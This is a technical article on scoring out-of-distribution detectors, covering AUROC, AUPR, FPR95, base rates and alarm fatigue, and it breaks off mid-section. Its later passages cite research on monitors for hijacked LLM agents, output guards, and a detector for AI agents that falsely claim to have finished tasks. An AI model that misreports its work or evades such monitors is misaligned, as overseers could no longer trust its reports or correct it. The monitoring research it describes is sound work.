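# Evaluation metrics for out-of-distribution detectors and what they mean when anomalies are rare

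## How an out-of-distribution detector is scored

A machine learning model's accuracy figures hold for inputs from the same source as its training data. In use, the model also receives inputs from elsewhere that it has no good basis for handling. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give two standard examples: a diagnostic system that misjudges a disease it never saw in training, and a self-driving car that should hand control to a human when the scene is unknown to it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs alongside the model, scores each input by how unlike the training data it is, and raises an alarm when the score is high enough.

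Inputs from the source that the detector treats as normal are called in-distribution (ID), or normal. Inputs from anywhere else are called OOD inputs, or anomalies. For a classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of object, including airplanes, birds and trucks, a photograph of an apple is an anomaly. A blurred photograph of a bird is less clear-cut, but it is usually counted as normal because its correct label is still one of the ten.

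Researchers compare detectors by a few summary metrics, chiefly AUROC and FPR95, and mostly compute them on test sets in which anomalies are about as common as normal inputs. In a working system, anomalies may be one input in thousands. How useful these results are to the operator of such a system depends on exactly what each metric counts, so this section starts with the definitions.

### A detector built on activations

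A neural network computes its answer in layers, and for every input each layer puts out a list of numbers, its activations. Inputs that the network processes alike have similar activations. A simple detector therefore records the activations of the training data and measures how far those of a new input lie from them. Ordinary distance does badly at this, since some activations vary widely among normal inputs and others hardly vary at all. The usual remedy is the Mahalanobis distance D, where

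D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

z is the new input's list of activations, μ is the average list over the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. D is the distance between z and μ after a rescaling that makes the training data equally spread in every direction. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. If an input differs from the average by 10 units in only the second activation, its distance is 1, which is unremarkable. The same difference in only the first activation gives a distance of 10.

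Implementations of the formula differ in detail. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detectors that monitor a reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error), applies it to the agent's recorded states and actions. It uses D² as the score and adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ for cases where there is too little data to invert the matrix safely. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark collection for image classifiers, includes a version that works on the output of the classifier's second-to-last layer. This version fits a separate bell-shaped distribution to each class, which makes sense if classes such as birds and trucks occupy different regions of that layer's output.

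Such a detector can catch only anomalies that change the values it examines. Mittag and his co-authors tested this on a simulated lunar lander. When they shifted all the lander's readings to a new range, detectors of this family caught the change almost perfectly. When they replaced each reading with one from a few steps earlier, as a slow sensor would, each reading still looked normal on its own, so detectors that judge states one at a time had no evidence of the change.

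### Threshold, rates and precision

A score raises no alarm until somebody picks a threshold. The rule is then simple: flag the input if its score is at or above the threshold, otherwise let it pass. With the anomaly as the positive class, four things can happen. The detector flags an anomaly (a true positive, TP), lets an anomaly pass (a false negative, FN, or miss), flags a normal input (a false positive, FP, or false alarm) or lets a normal input pass (a true negative, TN). Four ratios follow from the counts:

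- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of anomalies that the detector flags. Other names for it are true-positive rate and recall.
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal inputs that it flags, or the false-positive rate.
- Prevalence, or base rate = (TP + FN) / all inputs, the share of anomalies in the stream.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real anomalies.

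The detection rate is calculated from anomalies only, and the false-alarm rate from normal inputs only, so adding more normal inputs of the same kind changes neither. Precision has both groups in its denominator, so it falls as anomalies get rarer, even if the detector and threshold stay the same. A detector's operating point is its detection rate and false-alarm rate at a given threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and most of the metrics in the field summarize this trade-off in one number.

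### The ROC curve from ten inputs

In this example, a detector has scored four anomalies and six normal inputs, and we sort all ten from the highest score to the lowest. The threshold starts above every score, so nothing triggers an alarm, and we lower it past one input at a time.

| Score | True source | Detection rate once flagged | False-alarm rate once flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | anomaly | 1/4 | 0 |
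| 7.4 | anomaly | 2/4 | 0 |
| 6.8 | normal | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 6.2 | anomaly | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 4.5 | normal | 3/4 | 2/6 |
| 3.8 | anomaly | 4/4 | 2/6 |
| 3.1 | normal | 4/4 | 3/6 |
| 2.6 | normal | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| 1.9 | normal | 4/4 | 5/6 |
| 1.2 | normal | 4/4 | 6/6 |

Plotting each row as a point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis, and joining the points gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve rises by a quarter each time the threshold passes an anomaly and moves right by a sixth each time it passes a normal input. If a detector ranked every anomaly above every normal input, its curve would rise straight to the top left corner. The curve of a detector that scored at random would roughly follow the diagonal.

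AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting half. The four anomalies and six normal inputs in the example form 24 pairs with one of each, and the anomaly scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. In the other three pairs, the normal input at 6.8 scores higher than the anomalies at 6.2 and 3.8, and the normal input at 4.5 scores higher than the anomaly at 3.8. The area equals the fraction of correctly ordered pairs because each normal input contributes a column under the curve that is one sixth wide and as high as the share of anomalies that score above that input.

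AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so D and D² have the same AUROC. It also doesn't depend on which class a researcher calls positive. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, takes normal images as the positives and uses a classifier's confidence as the score, which is high for normal inputs. The AUROC is then the probability that a normal image has higher confidence than an anomaly. The same pairs count as correctly ranked when anomalies are the positives and the score is reversed, so no conversion is needed.

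AUROC also does not depend on how many inputs of each class the test set holds. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) call this desirable in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, but whether it is desirable when anomalies are rare is disputed.

### Metrics that depend on the mix

The precision-recall curve uses the same sweep of the threshold but plots precision against the detection rate. The area under it is AUPRC, which many papers shorten to AUPR. For the ten inputs, precision at the moment the threshold reaches each anomaly is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, and the average of the four is 0.854. (Joining the points with straight lines, another common way to get the area, gives 0.835.)

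Unlike AUROC, average precision changes when the roles are swapped. With normal inputs as the positives and the threshold swept from the lowest score up, it is 0.931. Liang and his co-authors report both forms, and their labels are still used. AUPR-Out, which has anomalies as the positives, tracks how trustworthy the alarms are. AUPR-In, which has normal inputs as the positives, tracks how trustworthy the absence of an alarm is. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark collection, reports AUPR-In simply as AUPR, but Zhang and colleagues made anomalies the positives in the later version, so AUPR means different things in the two releases. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark on medical images, reports both forms and uses their harmonic mean in its main results.

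AUPRC depends on prevalence, the share of anomalies in the test set. A detector that scores at random has an AUPR-Out equal to the prevalence, so the baseline for the 0.854 on the ten inputs is 0.4. Mittag and colleagues pair each score from a disturbed run with one from an undisturbed run at the same moment, which fixes the baseline at about 0.5. The Mahalanobis detector's average of 0.675 across their nine kinds of disturbance is a modest improvement on that. The largest benchmark in OpenOOD v1.5 has 45,000 normal test images. One of its anomaly sets has 49,000 images and another has 5,879, which give AUPR-Out baselines of about 0.52 and 0.12, so a detector's results on the two sets can't be compared without correcting for prevalence.

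A table in DeVries and Taylor (2018), *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, shows how much the ratio of anomalies to normal inputs can change AUPR on its own. They tested a baseline detector, which flags an image when the classifier's top class probability is low, with 10,000 normal images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Against a single anomaly set of 8,925 images, the AUROC was 94.1%, AUPR-In 95.8% and AUPR-Out 91.3%. Against five anomaly sets pooled together, nearly 49,000 images, the AUROC was again 94.1%, but AUPR-In dropped to 87.6% and AUPR-Out rose to 98.3%. The pooled images were not identical in difficulty, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the ratio. But the AUROC stayed the same and both AUPR figures moved in the direction expected from the new ratio, so the ratio is the obvious explanation.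 Anomalies outnumbered normal images by almost five to one in the pooled test, which raises AUPR-Out, whereas an operator would see far more normal inputs than anomalies.

Detection error is the metric that assumes equal numbers outright. It is the average of two shares, anomalies missed and normal inputs flagged:

detection error = ½ × (1 − detection rate) + ½ × false-alarm rate.

On the ten inputs, three thresholds each produce two mistakes. Flagging every input that scores 3.8 or higher gives two false alarms and a detection error of 0.167. A threshold of 6.2 gives one false alarm and one miss, for an error of 0.208, and a threshold of 7.4 gives two misses, for an error of 0.25. The errors differ because the formula gives the four anomalies the same total weight as the six normal inputs, so a miss adds more to the error than a false alarm does. The weights stay at one half each however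 rare anomalies are. An operator who used this formula to pick a threshold for a stream with one anomaly per thousand inputs would be weighting that anomaly as heavily as the other 999 inputs combined.

Papers also differ in how they compute detection error. Liang et al. use one fixed threshold, the one that lets 95% of normal images pass. The false-alarm rate is therefore always 5%, and the metric can't go below 2.5%, the value ODIN gets on images of pure noise. DeVries and Taylor search all thresholds and keep the lowest error. In one of their tests, with small photographs of other objects as anomalies, the baseline detector missed 44.9% of anomalies at the fixed threshold. Liang's formula would give a detection error of 25.0% for this test, about twice the 12.8% that DeVries and Taylor report. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) also uses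 the lowest error, and again assumes that both classes are equally likely.

### Two metrics with the name FPR95

FPR95 is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. Unlike AUROC, it describes a single operating point. Its meaning depends on whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs are treated as the positive class, and researchers have used both conventions.

Liang and his co-authors treated normal images as the positive class, so a true positive is a normal image that passes and a false positive is an anomaly that passes. Their FPR95 is the share of anomalies missed when the threshold lets 95% of normal images through. In their headline result, ODIN reduced FPR95 from the baseline's 34.7% to 4.3%. The baseline therefore missed about a third of the anomalies and ODIN missed one in 23, with both flagging 5% of the normal images. This convention is still in use. *OpenOOD*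 follows it, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* repeats the 2017 definition almost word for word.

Mittag and colleagues treat anomalies as the positive class, so a false positive is a false alarm, and FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies. Zhang and his co-authors also treat anomalies as positive, citing the general convention in machine learning and the subfield's founding paper. Anyone who refers to "the OpenOOD metrics" therefore has to specify which version of OpenOOD they mean.

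| | Normal inputs as positives | Anomalies as positives |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is set so that | 95% of normal inputs pass | the detector flags 95% of anomalies |
| The number reported is | the share of anomalies missed | the share of normal inputs flagged |
| With 1,000 inputs of each class, 10% means | 100 misses and 50 false alarms | 50 misses and 100 false alarms |
| Across detectors, the number leaves fixed | the false-alarm rate, at 5% | the detection rate, at 95% |

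The two versions of FPR95 measure different distances on the ROC curve. The normal-positive FPR95 is the vertical distance from the curve to the top of the plot at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The anomaly-positive FPR95 is the horizontal distance from the left edge to the curve at a detection rate of 95%. Converting one value into the other requires the curve itself. In the ten-input example, each class is so small that 95% of it has to mean all of it. Accepting every normal input misses two of the four anomalies, for a normal-positive FPR95 of 50%, while catching every anomaly flags two of the six normal inputs, for an anomaly-positive FPR95 of 33%.

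The bottom row of the table matters most to readers concerned about false alarms. A normal-positive FPR95 does not measure the false-alarm rate, which is 5% for every detector in the comparison. ODIN scores a perfect 0.0% on one set of noise images, but at that threshold it still flags one normal image in twenty.

The two conventions cause confusion because authors do not always keep them apart. Becktor and colleagues reviewed the papers they had to compare their results with, and found that one group treated anomalies as the positives and another treated normal inputs as the positives. They reported that these papers cite each other and swap the two calculations without saying so. They propose adding the subscript ID or OOD to FPR95, which is sensible, though in their own abstract they report an improvement in "FPR95" without a subscript. They read about ten papers, which is enough to show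 that the confusion exists but too few to show how common it is.

It is easy to find later work that confuses misses with false alarms. In their survey, Lu and his co-authors define FPR95 as the share of OOD samples that the detector classifies as ID, which treats normal samples as the positive class. Under that definition, FPR95 measures misses, but the same passage says it gives insight into "the model's propensity for false alarms". That description would be correct only if "alarm" meant a verdict of "normal", and no operator uses the word that way. A reader who relied on the survey would believe that a detector with a low FPR95 rarely raises false alarms.

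*OpenMIBOOD* treats anomalies as the positive class but defines FPR95 as the false-positive rate when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. With anomalies as positives, the false positives are the remaining 5% of ID inputs, so FPR95 would be 5% for every detector. The benchmark's reported figures must have been computed with either anomalies or ID data as the positive class, but the definition does not settle which.

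Software can also cause this mix-up. The metrics module of pytorch-ood, a library for researchers who test such detectors, treats anomalies as the positive class when it computes the false-positive rate (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*). Its documentation links to the ODIN paper for an explanation of the metric, but that paper treats normal inputs as the positive class. A researcher who compared a new detector's result from the library with ODIN's published table would be comparing the new detector's false alarms with ODIN's misses.

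### Two bell curves

A model with a single parameter, d, lets us convert between these metrics and see what a given AUROC means in errors. Suppose the scores of normal inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of anomalies follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a higher mean, d.

AUROC comes first. Draw one anomaly and one normal input and subtract the normal score from the anomaly's. The difference of two independent bell-curve variables is itself a bell-curve variable, here with mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The anomaly wins if the difference is above zero, so

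AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For FPR95 with normal inputs as positives, the threshold that lets 95% of normal inputs pass is 1.645, and the share of anomalies below it is Φ(1.645 − d). With anomalies as positives, the threshold that catches 95% of them is d − 1.645, and the share of normal inputs above it is also Φ(1.645 − d). Two curves of equal width are mirror images of each other, so in this model the two conventions give one number. The lowest detection error occurs at the midpoint between the curves and equals Φ(−d/2).

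| AUROC | Distance d | FPR95, either convention | Lowest detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 68% | 28% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 43% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 25% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The row for 0.99 is the running example. Suppose the activation-distance detector has that AUROC, which most papers would present as an excellent result. Then d is 3.29, or twice 1.645, so the threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs also catches 95% of anomalies, and it lies halfway between the curves. On a test set with equal numbers of normal inputs and anomalies, 95 of every 100 alarms are right, but that share falls as anomalies become rarer.

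Real scores may not form two bell curves of equal width. Squared Mahalanobis distances, for example, are skewed when there are few activations. Skew alone is not a problem, because the model only requires that some order-preserving transformation turn both groups into bell curves of equal width, and such a transformation does not change the ROC curve. Unequal widths do matter, and anomaly scores could easily be more spread out than normal ones because anomalies come from many sources. If the anomaly curve is three times as wide and the AUROC is 0.95, the normal-positive FPR95 is 12% and the anomaly-positive FPR95 is 39%. A careless reader comparing two papers on the same detector could mistake this difference between conventions for a threefold improvement.

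Liang's published results give a rough check on the model, because each row has both an AUROC and a normal-positive FPR95. ODIN's best-known result has an AUROC of 99.1% and an FPR95 of 4.3%, close to the model's prediction of 4.5%. Another row has an AUROC of 98.5% and an FPR95 of 7.5%, and the model predicts 7.7%. The baseline detector fits less well. At an AUROC of 95.3%, it missed 34.7% of anomalies, while the model predicts 23%.

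The model fails altogether in one row. With a classifier for a hundred kinds of object and images of random noise as anomalies, the baseline detector had an AUROC of 84.3%. The model predicts an FPR95 of 59% for that AUROC, but the measured value was 99.2%. The noise images scored higher than most of the normal photographs but lower than the highest-scoring 5% of them. At the threshold that flags that 5%, the detector therefore caught fewer than one noise image in a hundred, while flagging inputs at random at the same rate would have caught five.

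## The probability that an alarm is correct when anomalies are rare

If an operator runs the activation-distance detector on a live stream with the threshold from the balanced test, the detection rate stays at 95% and the false-alarm rate at 5%, provided that the normal and anomalous inputs each resemble those in the test. Precision was also 95% in the test, but it falls in the live stream by an amount that depends on the prevalence of anomalies.

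### Bayes' theorem and its odds form

Let π be the prevalence, TPR the detection rate and FPR the false-alarm rate. Among N inputs there are πN anomalies, and the detector flags TPR × πN of them. The other (1 − π)N inputs are normal, and it flags FPR × (1 − π)N of those. Precision is the first number of alarms divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

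This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an alarm given an anomaly into the probability of an anomaly given an alarm. It is easier to reason with as odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Dividing the true alarms by the false alarms, instead of by all alarms, gives

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

The odds that an alarm is correct equal the prior odds that an input is anomalous, multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. For the activation-distance detector, that ratio is 95/5, or 19. On a balanced test set the prior odds are 1, so the odds after an alarm are 19 to 1, which is the 95% probability from the test.

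A precision of 50% means the odds that an alarm is correct are 1, so the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate has to reach (1 − π)/π, where π is the prevalence of anomalies. That is 9 when one input in ten is an anomaly and 9,999 when one in ten thousand is. The detection rate can't exceed 100%, so the false-alarm rate has to be about as small as the prevalence, or smaller. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 100% only doubles the ratio, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.05% multiplies it by a hundred.

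*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that spot fabricated citations, notes that the detector with higher precision at one prevalence has higher precision at every prevalence, because each detector's ratio is multiplied by the same prior odds. A balanced test can therefore identify the better of two detectors at fixed thresholds, but both may still be useless in practice.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the formula on a detector whose alarms they could all check against official calendars of economic announcements. The detector scans the price of stock-index futures for sudden moves, which it takes as signs of an announcement. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates. Every central bank meeting day in the first set had an announcement, so no alarm could be false. On first Fridays of the month, with a prevalence of 82%, 9.0% of alarms were false.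 On a range of mid-month business days, with a prevalence of 10.5%, 81.7% were false. Measured precision on this last set was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7%, whereas averaging the precision from the first two sets would have given an estimate of 95.5%.

The detection rate carried over to the other sets less well than the precision formula might suggest. The detector caught 90% of the announcements on meeting days but only about two thirds in the other two sets. Huang and colleagues used each set's own rate in their predictions, but an operator with only test data doesn't know those rates. Using the 90% from the meeting days would have given a prediction of 23% for the last set, which is inaccurate but far closer to the observed value than 95.5%.

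### A million inputs a day

Suppose the activation-distance detector sees 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are anomalies. It flags 95 of the anomalies and 5% of the 999,900 normal inputs, which is 49,995. The operator gets 50,090 alarms, of which about one in 527 is correct, a precision of 0.19%. At one minute per alarm, checking a day's alarms would take about 835 hours, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts.

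With normal inputs as the positive class, even a perfect FPR95 of 0% would raise precision only from 0.19% to 0.20%, because the threshold used for FPR95 still flags 5% of normal inputs. The operator would get 50,095 alarms, of which 100 would be correct.

A stricter threshold may make alarms much more likely to be correct. An FPR95 of 0% means that every anomaly scores above 95% of the normal inputs, but it doesn't show how the anomalies rank against the remaining 5%. If every anomaly outscores those inputs too, a higher threshold can remove all the false alarms without missing any anomalies. Otherwise, removing all the false alarms also means missing some anomalies.

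For the running example, the model with two bell curves shows what a stricter threshold costs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector catches 58 of the 100 anomalies and raises 1,000 false alarms. Precision reaches 50% only when the false-alarm rate is down to about 0.002%, and by then the detector catches 21 anomalies and misses 79. (These figures come from the far tail of an assumed curve, where real scores may behave quite differently.)

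| Prevalence | TPR/FPR needed for 50% precision | Precision at 95% detection, 5% false alarms | Precision at 58% detection, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 68% | 98% |
| 1% | 99 | 16% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1.9% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.19% | 5.5% |
| 0.001% | 99,999 | 0.019% | 0.58% |

Once precision is low, a tenfold drop in prevalence cuts it almost tenfold. Operators often know the prevalence only to within a factor of ten, so they know the precision only to within a factor of ten. Even for fabricated citations, which people can count after the fact, *HALLMARK* treats the base rate as an estimate, because incident studies count affected papers and the calculation requires the share of faulty references.

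The number of false alarms hardly depends on prevalence. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* (2003) calculates it for a test on every blood donation. If the test wrongly flags 10% of healthy donors, it produces 1,390,000 false alarms a year, and if it wrongly flags 0.01%, it still produces 1,390. One attack a year would lead to about 3.7 true positives a year. If attacks were rarer, there would be fewer true positives, but the number of false alarms would be almost unchanged.

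### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers ran into this problem decades ago with intrusion detection systems, which read a computer's activity logs and raise an alarm when something looks like a break-in. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that such a system's usefulness depends mainly on its false-alarm rate, and much less on how many intrusions it catches. He starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

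He then imagines a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Twenty records in a million therefore belong to an intrusion, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. The site has one security officer, who also has other duties.

With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. Lowering the detection rate to a more realistic 70% reduces precision only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so the higher rate produces about 100 false alarms a day, compared with at most two real intrusions.

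He then compared his requirement with published test results. The detectors most similar to OOD detectors, which learn normal behavior and flag departures from it, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. For the systems that fell short, he estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand alarms would be correct. Some systems that search for the signatures of known attacks came close to the requirement, but he doubted that they would do as well in real use. In the largest of these tests, the organizers had varied the attacks between training and testing but had apparently kept the same background traffic, and false alarms are easy to avoid when that traffic doesn't change.

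The test results are now dated. The arithmetic still holds, but it depends on a prevalence that Axelsson chose himself, as he acknowledges. Twenty intrusions a day instead of two would raise the probability that an alarm is correct from 2% to 17%. He expected prevalence to fall, because faster computers write more log records and attacks would hardly increase as fast.

He also calculated the probability that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds. It was close to 100% whatever the detection rate, and he saw no cause for concern. But a disconnected alarm would also score 99.998%, so a high value is not evidence that the system detects anything.

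### How many false alarms people put up with

Low precision defeats an alarm system only if people stop responding to it. In Axelsson (1999), *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the first version of the argument, this was simply his belief. In the later version he cites studies of control rooms in power stations, mills and ships, and concedes that nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. He reads those studies as showing that most operators lose faith by the time half of all alarms are false. (He calls this a "50% false alarm rate", but it is a precision of 50%. In the sense used here, his false-alarm rate at that point is about 1 in 50,000.)

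Security analysts go on checking alarms by hand despite frequent false positives. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's networks, and interviewed 21. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed. Part of the reason analysts keep checking may be that many of the "false" alarms are what they call benign triggers. The tool has correctly found, say, an outdated version of Java, but the organization has a legitimate reason to keep it. An analyst who closes such an alarm has no reason to think the tool is broken. The paper also cites an earlier interview study in which practitioners did not consider false positives a major problem.

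This evidence comes from small samples that the researchers recruited through managers, and not all of it is reassuring. The same paper describes burnout and desensitization, and cites the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target. A new detection tool had caught the malware and a team in Bangalore forwarded the alarm to Minneapolis, but nobody there acted on it.

Experiments suggest that people adjust their response to alarms gradually as precision changes. A meta-analysis in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) found that people more often act on alarms without checking them as precision rises (a regression slope of 0.74), and more often look for further evidence as it falls (a slope of −0.52). These results show no sign of a collapse at 50% precision. But I would not extrapolate a straight line fitted to such experiments to one correct alarm in 527.

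The number of alarms matters as well as the share that are correct. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 people using a medical device's default alarm limits with 15 using limits suited to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. Across all 30 people, those who perceived a heavier workload tended to answer fewer alarms (a correlation of −0.54). According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, 86% to 99.5% of hospital monitor alarms are false. These monitors have led nurses to ignore alarms or wrongly switch them off. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* describes how three fishermen drowned off Scotland in April 2016 after their trawler flooded. The crew had turned off the flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them.

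So Axelsson's 50% is too strict as a general limit. A security officer can tolerate one false alarm a day alongside one or two real ones. At 50,090 alarms a day, Axelsson's conclusion holds without any assumptions about psychology, because one person can't look at them all.

### Steps, sessions and the unit of counting

A false-alarm rate depends on the unit over which it is measured. Consider a detector that monitors an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps. The detector may score each step, while the operator investigates whole sessions. Suppose the detector flags 0.1% of normal steps and its errors are independent. A normal session of 50 steps then raises no alarm with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1%, so the false-alarm rate per session is 4.9%.

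*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the general rule that, if errors are independent, a rate of p per step becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ per session of n steps. A rate of 5% per step becomes 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. Without assuming independence, we know only that the session rate lies between p and np, capped at 100%. In the 50-step example, it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. It is at the low end if the false alarms are concentrated in a few unusual sessions, and at the high end if no session has more than one. More test data on single steps can't narrow this range, because the session rate depends on how errors cluster within sessions.

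Prevalence also depends on the unit, and mixing units can give the wrong precision. If the million daily inputs are split into 20,000 sessions of 50 steps, and the 100 anomalous steps fall in 100 different sessions, the prevalence is 0.01% of steps but 0.5% of sessions. At the threshold with 58% detection and 0.1% false alarms per step, combining the step rates with the session prevalence would give a precision of 74%. The correct count by session is about 970 normal sessions and about 60 anomalous ones with an alarm, for a precision of about 6%.

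Axelsson's requirement of 1 false alarm in 100,000 events also depends on the unit being judged. He counts ten records as one event, so a system that judged each record separately would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in a million. He acknowledges that he "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records.

Researchers who test monitors for language models have started to count alerts by the session or the whole answer, the units an operator deals with. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, count alerts per 1,000 sessions, and one monitor in their tests flags a session if it flags any step in it. The guard in *SentGuard* (2026) checks a model's answer sentence by sentence as the model writes it, and a flag at any point in a safe answer makes the whole answer a false positive. Longer answers give such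 a guard more chances both to catch harm and to raise a false alarm. *TRACE* (2026) tested a similar guard and found that, on one benchmark, most of the false alarms came from the longest fifth of the safe answers.

One way to reduce false alarms is to require more than one high score. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares a guard that raises an alarm at the first token (a word or part of a word) above the threshold with another that waits for two suspicious tokens in a row. If errors were independent, the second rule would reduce a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token to one in a million per pair. Neighboring tokens share nearly all their context, so the real gain must be smaller. Waiting may also delay detection. With both guards allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%, the median delay was 17 tokens for the guard that waits and 8.3 for the other. The paper attributes this gap partly to the difference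 in rules.

### Cheap checks and second opinions

A detector with a precision of 0.19% can still be worth using. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses the household smoke alarm to explain why the body's defenses, such as vomiting and anxiety, so often go off unnecessarily. A needless response does little harm, while failing to respond to a real danger can be fatal, so the best setting produces many false alarms. If checking an alarm costs C and catching an anomaly saves B, checking every alarm is worthwhile when precision × B is greater than C. With one correct alarm in 527, the saving has to be more than 527 times the cost of a check. A check as quick as opening a window to clear the smoke from burnt toast easily meets that condition, but one that takes an engineer a day usually won't.

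A fast detector can also decide which inputs get a slower check. A language model that takes four seconds to judge an input would need 1,111 hours of computing for the million daily inputs, but only 56 hours for the 50,090 that the activation-distance detector flags. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) proposes a detector for this kind of triage, which takes about a millisecond to check whether an AI agent has falsely claimed to have finished a task. When it flags 10% of runs, it catches 72% of the false claims, and half its alarms are correct. These figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained a false claim, so anomalies were far from rare in this test. The slower check is also not necessarily better. When the strongest language-model judge flagged the same share of runs, it caught only 13% of the false claims.

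If a second detector with the same 95% and 5% rates checks the first one's alarms, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the odds that an alarm is correct rise by another factor of 19, which raises precision from 0.19% to 3.5%. A third such check raises it to 41% and a fourth to 93%. The four checks together miss about 19 of the 100 anomalies, because each passes on only 95% of the anomalies it receives.

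Two detectors that use similar features of an input are unlikely to make independent errors, because they tend to wrongly flag the same unusual but normal inputs. Suppose the second detector confirms 95% of the real anomalies but also flags 60% of the first detector's false alarms, instead of 5%. Its factor is then 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and precision only reaches 0.30%. An operator therefore has to measure the second detector's error rates on inputs that the first has flagged, since error rates measured on a fresh sample of normal inputs are likely to be too low.

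Having people check the alarms does not necessarily solve the problem, because they make mistakes too. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security operations center real alarms that the center had raised. The employees judged correctly whether there was a security problem in 83% of cases, though they could rarely justify the decision correctly. If a reviewer were right 83% of the time on both real and false alarms, and could check all 50,090 in a day, they would confirm 79 real anomalies and about 8,500 false ones. Precision would still be under 1%. Twelve people at one center can't establish a general rate, and a reviewer with more time or better evidence may do much better.

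All of this changes when anomalies are common. Precision is then high for almost any detector, and says little about its quality. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of whether language models can spot hidden intentions in other models' output, makes this point about its own judges, whose precision collapses at a prevalence of 5%. What an operator needs to watch in such a setting is the share of anomalies among the inputs that pass. The odds that an unflagged input is an anomaly are

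π / (1 − π) × (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR),

and for the activation-distance detector the second factor is 1/19. In the running example, five anomalies slip through among some 950,000 unflagged inputs. If a faulty sensor turned 90% of the day's inputs into anomalies of the same kind, the detector would miss 45,000 of them, and nearly a third of the inputs it let pass would be anomalies. At the much stricter threshold that makes half of the alarms right on an ordinary day, it would miss about 710,000. The jump from some 40 alarms a day to about 190,000 would still reveal the fault, which is enough if the operator can shut the system down in time, but not if each missed input does harm of its own.

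## Theoretical arguments over which summary number to report

A researcher who publishes a detector usually doesn't know how rare anomalies will be where it is used, or how serious its mistakes will be there. The operator of a particular system can at least estimate both. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats comparing methods and choosing a model for deployment as separate tasks. Much of the dispute over metrics comes from applying an answer for one task to the other.

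### What AUROC averages

AUROC is attractive for comparing papers because it needs no threshold, no costs and no prevalence.

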